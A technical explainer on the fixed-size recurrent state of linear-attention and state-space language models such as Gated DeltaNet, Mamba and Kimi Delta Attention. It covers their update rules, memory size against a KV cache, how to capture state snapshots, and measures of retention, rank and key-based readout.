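# Reading the fixed-size recurrent state of linear-attention and state-space models

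## What the recurrent state is and how it differs from a key-value cache

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it needs a record of the earlier tokens to choose the next one. A transformer, the standard design since 2017, stores a pair of vectors for every past token in each of its attention layers. This store is called the key-value cache (KV cache), and it grows with the text. Linear-attention and state-space models instead keep a recurrent state, which is a set of arrays that they update with each new token and whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text.

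A KV cache has an entry for each token, so an investigator who wants to know what a model has retained from a document can at least find the entry for a given word. A recurrent state has no such entries, because the contributions of all tokens are combined in the same numbers, some of them decayed and some partly overwritten. Finding out what the state holds therefore requires its own methods, which depend on how each token changes the state.

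### Keys, values and queries

An attention layer receives one vector xₜ for each token t. It multiplies this vector by three weight matrices, which training has fixed, and obtains three new vectors:

kₜ = W_k xₜ,  vₜ = W_v xₜ,  qₜ = W_q xₜ

The key k is the address of the token's entry, the value v is the content of the entry, and the query q is the address that the current token looks up. The layer appends the new key and value as an extra column to two matrices, Kₜ and Vₜ, and computes its output from them:

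yₜ = Vₜ softmax(Kₜᵀ qₜ)

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) breaks this formula into three steps. First, the layer takes the dot product of the query with every stored key to get one score per token. Next, the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the stored values, using these weights. In practice, a layer runs several smaller copies of this procedure in parallel, called heads, each with its own keys, values and queries.

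The layer uses each query only once and can then discard it, but it must keep the keys and values because any later query may match them. After t tokens, the cache therefore has t columns of each. The computation per token also grows. Token 1,000 compares its query with 1,000 keys, and the total computation for a text grows with the square of its length. Later tokens don't change entries already in the cache.

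### From a sum over tokens to one matrix

Linear attention follows from removing the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give the derivation in a few lines. Without the softmax, the output is

yₜ = Vₜ (Kₜᵀ qₜ)

Matrix multiplication is associative, so the brackets can move:

yₜ = (Vₜ Kₜᵀ) qₜ

The product in brackets is a sum with one term per token:

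yₜ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) qₜ

Each term v kᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th coordinate of the value times the b-th coordinate of the key. Calling the whole sum Sₜ gives a rule for writing and a rule for reading:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The layer can now discard the individual keys and values and keep only S, a matrix with one row per value coordinate and one column per key coordinate. The softmax prevented this because it exponentiates each score separately before the values are weighted, so the individual keys must still be available when the query arrives.

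Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (2, 3), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (5, 1). The state is then a matrix with rows (2, 5) and (3, 1). Reading the state with the query (1, 0) returns exactly the first value, (2, 3). If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first, the same query returns (2, 3) plus 0.6 times (5, 1), or (5, 3.6). The extra (3, 0.6) is crosstalk, the part of a read that comes from other pairs with overlapping keys.

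The sum does not preserve the individual keys and values. In the example, the matrix with rows (2, 5) and (3, 1) would have been the same if the two keys had been (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the values (3.5, 2) and (−1.5, 1), so we can't tell from the matrix alone which pairs produced it. Knowing which keys a trained model produces narrows the possibilities, but that knowledge has to come from outside the state.

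Many linear-attention models pass keys and queries through a function φ and replace the softmax's exponential of k·q with φ(k)·φ(q). The same derivation applies, with φ(k) as the key and φ(q) as the query. To make the weights sum to one, such a layer also keeps a vector zₜ, the running sum of φ(k), and divides each read by zₜ·φ(qₜ). The formulas below omit φ and z.

### The state as fast weights

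This arithmetic predates the transformer. In papers from 1991 to 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system of two neural networks. A slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, computes two vectors from each input and adds their outer product to the weight matrix of a second, fast network. The fast network multiplies the input by its current weights to produce the output. Schlag and colleagues found that these equations match those of linear attention, apart from normalisation and two small differences. The early version could apply a nonlinear function to the matrix after each write, and it read the matrix with the input itself instead of a separate query.

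Earlier memories built from outer products, in the 1960s and 1970s, associated given patterns using a rule fixed by the designer. Schmidhuber's slow network learned which vectors to associate by gradient descent, and W_k and W_v serve the same purpose in today's language models.

S can be seen as the weight matrix of a one-layer linear network that exists only for the current text. Irie and Gershman contrast it with the hidden state of a conventional recurrent network, which is a single vector of activations. A researcher can therefore treat S either as data to measure and classify or as a function to test by feeding it a chosen vector and examining the output.

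### How the update rules forget

Plain addition never removes anything from the state, so writes to a fixed-size matrix eventually interfere with one another. In a head whose keys have 128 coordinates, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. Later designs therefore modify the old state before each new write. In the table, αₜ is the decay gate and βₜ is the write strength. The layer computes both from the current token, and both normally lie between 0 and 1. Diag(αₜ) is a matrix with the vector αₜ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix.

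| Rule | Update | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition (linear attention) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | It forgets nothing, and old pairs only become harder to separate. |
| Scalar decay (Mamba-2) | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | It fades every earlier pair by the same factor. |
| Per-channel decay (gated linear attention) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ | It fades each key coordinate, a column of S, at its own rate. |
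| Delta rule (DeltaNet) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | It removes some or all of what the state returned for the current key. |
| Gated delta rule (Gated DeltaNet) | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | It fades everything by one factor and also removes the old value at the current key. |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | It fades each column at its own rate and also removes the old value at the current key. |

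Under the scalar rule, the state at time t contains the pair from token i multiplied by all the gates since, αᵢ₊₁ × … × αₜ. With a constant gate of 0.99, a pair keeps 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500. This decay shrinks old content relative to newer content without changing its direction. Unless a gate reaches zero, a faded pair in principle remains in the state, summed with the newer pairs.

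The delta rule updates the state at one address at a time. The layer reads the state with the new key to get the old value, Sₜ₋₁kₜ. It then subtracts a share βₜ of the old value at the key's address and adds the same share of the new value. If the key has length one, reading with it again immediately after the update returns (1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new one, so at βₜ = 1 the new value completely replaces the old. A query at right angles to the key returns the same result as before the update. If a stored pair's key partly overlaps with the new key, the pair loses part of its content.

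Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give a second interpretation of the same formula. The delta rule is exactly one step of gradient descent, with step size β, on the error ½‖Sk − v‖², where Sk is what the state returns for a key k and v is the value it should return. In this sense the layer trains its fast weights on each key-value pair as the pair arrives. This complicates tracing a state back to single tokens, because the matrix a token adds depends on the difference between the new value and what the state already held, and so on all the earlier text, whereas under plain addition or decay it depends only on that token's key and value.

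Yang and colleagues combined the two mechanisms because a decay gate can clear the memory at once when the subject changes, but it cannot remove one association and keep the rest. The delta rule can replace a single association but cannot quickly clear many. Their tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, which asked each model to retrieve an item hidden in long filler text, are consistent with this explanation. When the item was a passkey in 8K tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet scored 98.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 30.4. When it was a number in 4K tokens of ordinary prose, which leaves much more to clear from memory, DeltaNet scored 18.6 per cent, Mamba-2 56.2 and Gated DeltaNet 92.2. Gated DeltaNet's score on this second task fell to 29.6 per cent at 8K tokens, so the combined rule delays the loss of information but does not prevent it.

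*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the single decay factor of Gated DeltaNet with one for each key coordinate. When all these factors are equal, the update is that of Gated DeltaNet, as the comparison of update rules in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows. The decay acts first, so the delta rule subtracts what the decayed state returns. Papers differ in whether the rows or the columns of the state matrix S correspond to key coordinates, so anyone comparing formulas or code has to check this first. *LeapQuant* (2026), which presents a method for storing these states in fewer bits, puts key coordinates in rows, so the decay multiplies S from the left.

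### Mamba's step size

State-space models reach almost the same place from control theory and use other names. They begin with a continuous system in which a hidden vector h changes over time under an input x. A model that reads separate tokens has to turn this into steps, and the length of a step is Δ. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the recurrence of the first two Mamba models as

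hₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

Here x is a single number, one channel of the token's representation, and A is negative, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1. The model is selective because it computes Δ, B and C from each token. Earlier state-space models used the same values throughout a text, so they could not treat an important word differently from a filler word.

The step size Δ controls both how much the layer forgets and how strongly it writes the new input. If A = −1 and Δ = 0.01, the layer keeps 99 per cent of its old state and gives the new input a weight of 0.01, so it nearly skips the token. If Δ = 2, it keeps 13.5 per cent and gives the new input a weight of 2. Gated DeltaNet controls forgetting and writing separately, using two independent numbers, α and β.

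The recurrence looks as if it had a vector for its state, but the vector belongs to one channel only. In Mamba-2 the channels of a head share the same Δ, A, B and C. Writing their hidden vectors as the rows of a matrix gives

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + (Δₜxₜ) Bₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜ Cₜ

where αₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ) and xₜ is now the vector of all the channels in the head. The write is an outer product, with B as the key and Δx as the value, and C is the query. Mamba-2 is thus linear attention with a scalar decay, and a method that works on v kᵀ writes applies to it directly. The first Mamba model also adds Δx times Bᵀ, but each entry of its state decays at its own rate, so no single factor describes how a whole pair fades.

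Mamba-3 departs from this pattern in ways that affect how its state can be read. Its update adds a weighted copy of the previous token's write to the current one, so one step can add two outer products. It also rotates keys and queries by angles computed from the text, so matching a later query to a stored key requires accounting for the rotations of all the tokens between them. One variant replaces the outer product with a product of two small matrices, so a single token writes several key-value pairs at once. Lahoti and colleagues report that this variant, with a state size of 64, predicts text as well as Mamba-2 with a state size of 128.

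### The convolution state

Most recurrent layers of this kind also keep a second, much smaller record called the convolution state. Before a layer computes its write, a short convolution mixes each token's representation with those of the few tokens just before it, so the layer has to store those few representations to process the next token. Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen3 5*, a reference page for software that runs the Qwen3.5 models, gives a default convolution width of four, which covers the current token and the three before it.

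The convolution state has a fixed size, as the matrix S does, but otherwise behaves like a tiny cache. It holds a separate vector for each recent token and drops each vector after three more steps. The convolution also makes keys and values depend on short runs of tokens instead of single ones, so the same word can go into S under different keys when it follows different words, even in the first layer. Mamba-3 can do without the short convolution because its two-token write already does some of the same mixing.

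### A size comparison

Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has both kinds of layer and so allows a direct count. According to the model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, the model has 24 layers in six groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. That makes 18 recurrent layers. Each has 16 heads, and each head keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. The matrices together hold

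18 × 16 × 128 × 128 = 4,718,592 numbers

The six attention layers each store keys and values for two heads, with 256 coordinates per vector. (The card lists eight query heads, but groups of four share the same keys and values.) Each token therefore adds

6 × 2 × 2 × 256 = 6,144 numbers

to the cache. Dividing one figure by the other gives 768. At 768 tokens, perhaps 600 words of English, the two records are equally large, and from the 769th token on the cache is larger.

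| Text length in tokens | Numbers in the recurrent state | Numbers in the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,718,592 | 614,400 |
| 768 | 4,718,592 | 4,718,592 |
| 10,000 | 4,718,592 | 61,440,000 |
| 262,144 (the model's native limit) | 4,718,592 | 1,610,612,736 |

At the native context limit, the cache is about 341 times the size of the recurrent state, although only a quarter of the layers produce it. Including the convolution state, which holds about 330,000 numbers at a width of four, only slightly raises the length at which the cache becomes larger, to 822 tokens. Precision has a larger effect. The Modular page lists 32-bit numbers for the recurrent state, while serving software commonly stores the cache in 16 bits. At those precisions, the recurrent state takes about 19 megabytes, and the cache passes it at 1,536 tokens.

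*SinkState* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an NVIDIA model with 21 Mamba-2 layers of 96 heads, each with an 80-by-128 matrix. Its state holds about 20.6 million numbers, more than four times as many as the Qwen model's.

For a 100-token text, the Qwen model's state is nearly eight times as large as its cache. The state is still harder to read, because it spreads information about the 100 tokens over all its entries, while the cache groups its 614,400 numbers by token.

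### Hybrid models at the end of 2026

Qwen3.5-2B is a hybrid model, with both recurrent and attention layers. Hybrids have become common among large open-weight models because recurrent layers need less compute and memory on long texts, while attention layers are better at retrieving exact details. Zhang and colleagues report that their hybrid, Kimi Linear, cuts the KV cache by up to 75 per cent and outperforms a model with attention in every layer trained with the same recipe.

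Qwen models have kept combining Gated DeltaNet with attention from version 3.5 through 3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Qwen3.8-27B again uses a three-to-one ratio, with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers in Qwen's published layout. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026 as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture, still pairs Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention. By early December, Qwen's *Collections* page listed weights for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model.

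Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of multi-head latent attention, according to its model card. Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token and recovers the keys and values from it, so its cache is smaller but still grows with the text. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4, 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24. In sparse attention, each query selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the positions it skips remain available to later queries. This limits how much of the cache each token reads but does not shorten the cache.

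Jiang and colleagues also count NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash among the leading hybrids. The GLM model uses Kimi Delta Attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-H1, both from 2025, combine Mamba-2 with attention. Falcon-H1 runs the two in parallel within each layer instead of alternating them.

A hybrid model therefore has two records of the same text, the key-value cache and the recurrent state. An investigator can recover the cache as it stood after the first 500 tokens by deleting the entries for all later tokens. The recurrent state cannot be recovered this way, because each token overwrites it. *LeapQuant* notes that serving systems that may need to return to an earlier state have to save states as they go or recompute them.

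In a hybrid model, the cache and the recurrent state also depend on each other. An attention layer computes its keys and values from vectors that already include what the recurrent layers below it read from their states, and the recurrent layers above it write what attention retrieved into their own states. When a hybrid correctly answers a question about an earlier passage, we can't tell from the answer alone whether the information came from the cache or the state. Erasing the passage's entries from the cache does not remove its trace from the state.

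## Capture the state and measure how much of it is in use

To examine a recurrent state, an investigator first needs a copy of it from a known point in the text. Two measurements require no training and no knowledge of what the text was about. The decay gates, recorded while the model reads, show how much weight each token's write still has. The singular values of the state matrices show how many directions are in use.

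### What to save and when

A complete snapshot of a hybrid model has three parts: the matrix S of every recurrent head, the convolution state of every recurrent layer, and the keys and values of the attention layers. Model code often stores them side by side. For example, the cache code of one hybrid model on Hugging Face gives each layer fields named recurrent_state, conv_state and attn_state. Someone who only wants to measure S can ignore the other two parts, but a model can continue correctly from a snapshot only if all three come from the same token. *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (2026) describes a setup in which the software may find the attention entries for a passage but be unable to resume there because it lacks the recurrent and convolution states from the same point. Without the convolution state, the keys and values of the next three tokens are wrong, and the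 layer writes the errors into S.

Software can cut a KV cache back to an earlier token, but it can't do the same with S, so an investigator needs a separate copy of S for each position of interest. The serving program vLLM updates a Mamba state in place. A PyTorch post on vLLM lists that state at about 2.57 MiB and each 16-token block of the KV cache at about 64 KiB. *HiState* (2026) explains that without the right copy, a system has to reprocess the text from the last checkpoint (a saved state) or from the beginning.

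In-place updates also make it easy to save the state incorrectly. In Python, `saved = state` only gives the same memory a second name. After 100 more tokens, `saved` contains the newest state, so comparing "before" and "after" shows no difference. In PyTorch, `state.clone()` makes an independent copy.

Fast serving software can make the state harder to capture. *DeltaLog* (Lin, Sun and Sun, 2026) speeds up generation by leaving the large matrix unchanged for several tokens and logging the recent writes as pairs of vectors. A copy of the matrix alone is then a few tokens out of date, so a correct snapshot must include the log and the accumulated decay. SinkState, built by Jiang and colleagues, stores most states only as factors whose product approximates S. For research, a plain implementation that keeps the full matrix is safer.

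A model processes a prompt many tokens at a time and doesn't produce S after each one, so the token boundary has to be chosen with some care. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the Mamba-2 computation yields intermediate states only at the ends of chunks. *FrontierReplay* (2026) reports that serving systems such as vLLM and SGLang usually get a mid-prompt state by ending a forward pass at that point. The stock server of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal devices, saves checkpoints this way at the boundaries of user messages and near the end of a prompt. Each checkpoint copies about 50 MiB of recurrent state for the model in *Tandem* (2026). An investigator can likewise run the model up to the chosen token, copy the arrays, and then run the rest of the prompt.

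During generation, the state does not yet include the token the model has just produced, because the model processes that token only at the next step. Speculative decoding causes a different mismatch. A fast drafting step proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, so S may include tokens that the model then rejects. A KV cache can drop the rejected tokens' entries. For the recurrent state, according to another PyTorch post, SGLang gives each draft token its own copy, so it can return to the last accepted token. Turning off speculative decoding avoids this mismatch.

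Snapshots should store S in 32-bit numbers. Jiang and colleagues do so even for models with 4-bit weights, as do Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026) in *SPARE*, a method for compressing recurrent states. The gates need the same precision. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that computing Mamba-2's step sizes and decays in BF16, a common 16-bit format, introduced errors of about 0.001. Just below 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a gate of 0.999 rounds to 1 and the layer seems to forget nothing.

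One way to test a snapshot is to restore it and compare the next-token probabilities with those of an uninterrupted run. Matching text is weaker evidence. *Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache* (2026) warns that identical output tokens over a limited stretch do not show that the restored state is identical or that later output will match.

### The state is not the layer's output

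"Hidden state" means the recurrent state in the Mamba equations, but in common model code, `hidden_states` are the vectors that one layer passes to the next. A study of "Mamba's hidden states" may therefore not have examined the recurrent state.

In the Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, a layer's output is a vector of 1,024 numbers per token, while its recurrent state, S, has 262,144. To produce the output, the layer reads S with the current query, adds a term directly from the current token, and then applies a gate and a projection. The output may therefore contain a fact that came from the current token instead of S, and it may lack a fact that S holds under a key the current query does not match. Before relying on such a study, a reader should check the shape of the array. A recurrent state has one matrix per head, with value and key dimensions, whereas a layer output has one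 vector per token.

### Retention measured from the gates

Under scalar decay, a write's remaining weight is the product of all later gates. If the gate is constant, the weight falls by half every

ln 2 / (−ln α) tokens.

This half-life is 6.6 tokens at α = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. A small difference in α therefore matters far more near 1 than at lower values.

Real gates change with every token, so the half-life of a particular write is the number of following tokens it takes for −ln α to add up to 0.693. In Mamba-2, −ln α is the step size Δ times a constant for each head, so it is enough to sum the step sizes. Chen and colleagues do this because multiplying many gates directly can be numerically unstable. In Kimi Delta Attention, each key coordinate has its own gate, so a head with 128 key coordinates has 128 half-lives. A stored key therefore changes direction as it fades, whereas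 entries in a KV cache do not decay.

The gates are not enough under the delta rule, where later keys also erase. Suppose a layer stores the value v under a key k of length one, and a later token has key k′, also of length one. The update multiplies the old state by (I − βk′k′ᵀ), and reading with k then returns

(1 − β(k·k′)²) v

from the old pair. If the two keys have an overlap of 0.6 and β is 1, only 64 per cent of the value comes back, although the gate may have been exactly 1 throughout. For a long text, one multiplies the stored key by each later update matrix in turn:

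rᵢ = kᵢᵀ × αᵢ₊₁(I − βᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁ᵀ) × … × αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

The product rᵢkᵢ is the share of the original write that a read with the original key still returns. Computing it requires the gates and every later key and write strength; the gates alone give an upper limit.

Chen and colleagues used the gates to study Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8K tokens. Three of the first eight heads in layer 38 had not learned to use their gates to forget. In these heads, the first token kept more than 99.7 per cent of its weight after 8K tokens, which is equivalent to a constant gate with a half-life of about 1.9 million tokens.

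The models found a five-digit passkey in filler text almost perfectly within the training length of 8K tokens, except for the smallest model. Beyond 16K, they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was among the most recent tokens. Crosstalk from too many retained writes can explain this failure on recent tokens, but loss of old information cannot. When Chen and colleagues fed the 370-million-parameter model a long run of newline characters, the variance of some heads' states rose sharply past the training length, mostly because of a few outlying channels. The convolution states stayed stable.

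They then forced the model to forget, without retraining it. In one test they multiplied every gate by 0.9999, which by itself limits the half-life to 6,931 tokens, and weakened each write by a quarter. In another they kept only the writes of the most recent r tokens by calculating

Sₜ − (αₜ₋ᵣ₊₁ × … × αₜ) Sₜ₋ᵣ

Both changes reduced the damage on long texts, which supports the excess-retention explanation, but the first worsened predictions on short texts. When the state is updated by plain addition or scalar decay, the subtraction can also be used to isolate exactly what one passage added to the state, given two snapshots and the gates between them.

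Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to states so large relative to the training texts that the models could predict well without forgetting. The training length at which forgetting appeared grew linearly with state size, and was about 62,000 tokens by the fitted line for the 370-million-parameter model. After further training on longer texts, that model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly at 256K tokens. The 2024 gate readings therefore describe particular models and their training. The study did not cover layers with a delta rule.

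### How many directions a state can have

Retention describes single writes. To describe the whole matrix, one can use the singular value decomposition, which expresses S as a sum of outer products:

S = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u are of length one and at right angles to one another, and so are the vectors w. The numbers σ are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. Each term is a component of S. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of S, often called its energy.

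The rank of S is the number of singular values that are not zero. For a matrix of d by d it cannot exceed d, nor can it exceed the number of tokens t. The proof takes a few lines. The state starts as zero, with rank 0. Each update first multiplies the old state by a number or a matrix, which cannot increase its rank. It then adds one outer product, which has rank 1. Each token can therefore raise the rank by at most 1, which gives

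rank(S) ≤ min(t, d).

This limit holds for every update rule from plain addition to Kimi Delta Attention, though it is looser for a Mamba-3 layer that adds several outer products per token. With d = 128, the rank after 60 tokens can be at most 60, so comparing heads is informative only on longer texts.

In practice, rounding makes nearly every singular value slightly different from zero, so researchers count only those above some threshold. In *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted singular values larger than 10⁻⁴ times the largest one in Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers and 128-by-128 states. The heads fell into two groups of roughly equal size. In one group the count rose until it reached the limit of 128, and in the other it stayed low throughout the text. Both kinds of head occurred across all the recurrent layers,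 without an obvious pattern.

The division was stable. Ranking a layer's heads by their counts at widely separated points, such as tokens 128 and 2,048, gave correlations above 0.90 in most layers. The same heads had low counts on encyclopedia text, program code and mathematical papers, although the entries of S differed greatly. On endlessly repeated characters or numbers, however, the counts were smaller and rose and fell with the repetition. Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the division must persist, but it assumes that once a head's rank stops growing at one token, it never grows again. This assumption can fail when one token repeats and a new one follows, so the evidence for stability comes from the measurements.

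To find out which heads matter, Sun and colleagues removed each group in turn.

| Model and test | All heads | Without high-rank heads | Without low-rank heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, retrieval from long text | 93.8% | 90.6% | 46.9% |
| Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 25.0% |
| Thinking, retrieval from long text | 90.6% | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| Thinking, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 65.6% | 25.0% |

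Removing low-rank heads did more harm than removing high-rank ones in every case. Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store every token and fill up with noise, while low-rank heads keep a clean record of selected items. They therefore prune the heads with the highest combined score for rank and overall size. They report that this reduces the state's memory by 38.9 per cent, but do not show how they calculated the figure.

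The evidence that the high-rank heads are redundant is weaker than the paper suggests. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, so each test probably had 32 questions, and the fall from 93.8 to 90.6 per cent would be a single question. The Thinking model lost almost a third of its retrieval accuracy without these heads. The paper's section on stability over time also describes the redundant heads as low-rank, while the abstract and the pruning section describe them as high-rank, which is the only reading that fits the pruning results.

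### Why counts of directions disagree

A threshold of 10⁻⁴ is very permissive, because a component just above it has about one hundred-millionth of the energy of the largest. It also makes the count sensitive to precision. By a rough estimate, rounding a 128-by-128 state of rank 1 to BF16 would push dozens of the other singular values above the threshold.

Other studies use stricter measures. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, use the stable rank,

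(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

which needs no threshold and equals d only if all d singular values are the same. Wan and colleagues count the components needed to reach 95 per cent of the energy. Jiang and colleagues report the number needed for 99 per cent, but their compression system keeps every component above a set fraction of the largest, 10⁻² for Qwen models and 3 × 10⁻³ for NVIDIA's Nemotron models.

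The results can differ widely for the same matrix, such as a state with one singular value of 100, seven of 10 and 120 of 0.1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Singular values above 10⁻⁴ of the largest (Sun and colleagues) | 128 |
| Singular values above 10⁻² of the largest (Jiang and colleagues, Qwen models) | 8 |
| Components for 99% of the energy (Jiang and colleagues) | 7 |
| Components for 95% of the energy (Wan and colleagues) | 3 |
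| Stable rank (Nazari and Rusch) | 1.07 |

A head can use all 128 directions and still have nearly all its energy in a few. About half of the heads in Qwen3-Next reach full rank by the first measure. This is consistent with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who found that 2 to 15 components held 99 per cent of the energy in Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Kimi-Linear-48B, on sequences of 64K tokens. A reported rank means little without its definition, and a snapshot should come with the full list of singular values.

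Nazari and Rusch show that such an uneven spectrum can make reads sensitive to errors in the query. They divide the stable rank by d to get the rank utilisation u, and prove that for a state of full column rank, the worst-case amplification of a relative error in the query is at least 1/√u. If u is 1/16, a 1 per cent error in the query can therefore become an error of 4 per cent or more in the output. The worst case occurs when the query lies along the weakest direction of S and the error lies along the strongest.

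### Do the weak directions matter?

Compression experiments test whether a model can do without the directions that hold little energy. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key coordinates, and so half of the state, from a pure Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters. After some further training, its perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of prediction error, was 16.3, against 16.8 for the original. But its accuracy at finding an item hidden in 4K tokens fell from 81.3 to 61.9 per cent. In the hybrid Qwen3.5 9B, accuracy on this task stayed at 100 per cent after the same reduction, probably because the attention layers could still retrieve the item. A test of a hybrid can therefore miss damage to its recurrent state.

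Wan and colleagues compressed another pure Gated DeltaNet model of the same size, with 192 heads and 256-by-256 states, without further training. They used sample text to choose a fixed set of key directions for each head, and gave more directions to heads with richer spectra. Accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test fell from 70.5 per cent with the full 48 MiB of states to 60.4 per cent at 12 MiB and 56.8 per cent at 6 MiB. Removing whole key coordinates with Nazari and Rusch's method gave 33.2 per cent at 12 MiB and 23.4 per cent at 6 MiB, which is no better than guessing. The directions a head uses evidently don't line up with individual coordinates of its keys, so looking for unused columns of S is a poor way to find spare capacity.

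SinkState makes smaller cuts and updates them as the text proceeds. It reduced the peak memory for recurrent states by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 in four hybrid models, and retrieval from 16K-token texts fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. These models also had attention layers that could have done the retrieval, so the result doesn't establish that the discarded components held no useful information. In a state whose largest singular value is 100, a fact stored once with strength 1 may have only one ten-thousandth of the main component's energy and still be needed to answer a later question.

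### Directions that later tokens use

The spectrum of S includes directions that the model may never read. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma et al., 2025) measures how much of the memory reaches later outputs. The effective state-size at a given position in the text is the rank of a matrix with a column for every earlier token and a row for every token from that position on. Each entry is the weight with which the earlier token's value enters the later token's output. In linear attention with scalar decay, this weight is q·k times the decays in between, and in ordinary attention it is the softmax weight. In a linear system whose weights do not depend on the input, the effective state-size equals the size of the smallest state that could produce the same outputs. It is a lower bound on that size in today's language models, because their gates and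 keys depend on the text.

In practice, Parnichkun and colleagues either count singular values above a chosen tolerance or calculate an average count from the entropy of the whole spectrum. The measure also works for a KV cache, where its upper limit is the number of tokens so far instead of the fixed size of S. It requires a continuation, and different continuations can give different results for the same snapshot.

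Researchers trained small models to recall values paired with given keys. Effective state-size, divided by the number of pairs, correlated with accuracy more closely than the nominal size of the memory did. Some models failed because their effective state-size had reached its maximum, so only a larger state could help them. Others had spare capacity that they had not learned to use.

In Falcon Mamba 7B, effective state-size dropped at separator tokens between texts, which is consistent with the model clearing old material there. Parnichkun and colleagues then trained four one-billion-parameter models. The drop was largest with softmax attention, smaller with gates computed from the text, smaller still with fixed decay, and absent in plain linear attention. The larger a model's drop, the better it recalled earlier word pairs.

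### What the spectrum leaves open

These measurements count the directions in use but do not show what any of them means. Rotating every stored value in the same way changes the contents of S completely but leaves its singular values the same. The concentration of energy in one direction also does not depend on the text making sense. Jiang and colleagues found that the strongest direction captured 39 to 74 per cent of the energy of the queries, keys and values on text from books in most cases, and 72 to 90 per cent on random tokens.

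A component also doesn't usually correspond to one stored pair, because the decomposition requires its directions to be at right angles to each other and chooses them by the size of their output. For example, the two-token state with rows (2, 5) and (3, 1) stores (2, 3) under the key (1, 0) and (5, 1) under the key (0, 1). Its strongest component has the key direction (0.53, 0.85), which neither token used. Reading the state in that direction returns about (5.3, 2.4), a mixture of both values.

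## Recover a stored value with its key

An investigator who knows a token's key can multiply S by that key, as the layer does, instead of decomposing S. The key must be the vector the layer used in the write, after the short convolution and any normalisation, so the investigator normally has to record it while the model processes the text.

### The wanted value plus crosstalk

Suppose a layer has stored n pairs by plain addition. Multiplying S by the key of pair i gives

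S kᵢ = (kᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + the sum of (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ over all other pairs j

If the key has length one, the first term is exactly the value stored with it. The rest is crosstalk, the sum of every other value weighted by the overlap between its key and kᵢ. The crosstalk is zero for every possible set of values only if all these overlaps are zero, meaning the keys are at right angles to one another. At most d such keys fit in d dimensions, so Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear-attention head can return at most d values without error.

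### Two overlapping keys

Let the first key be (1, 0) with the value (1, 0), and the second key (0.6, 0.8) with the value (0, 1). Both keys have length one, and their overlap is 0.6. Adding the two outer products gives

S = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Reading with the first key returns (1, 0.6), which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second.

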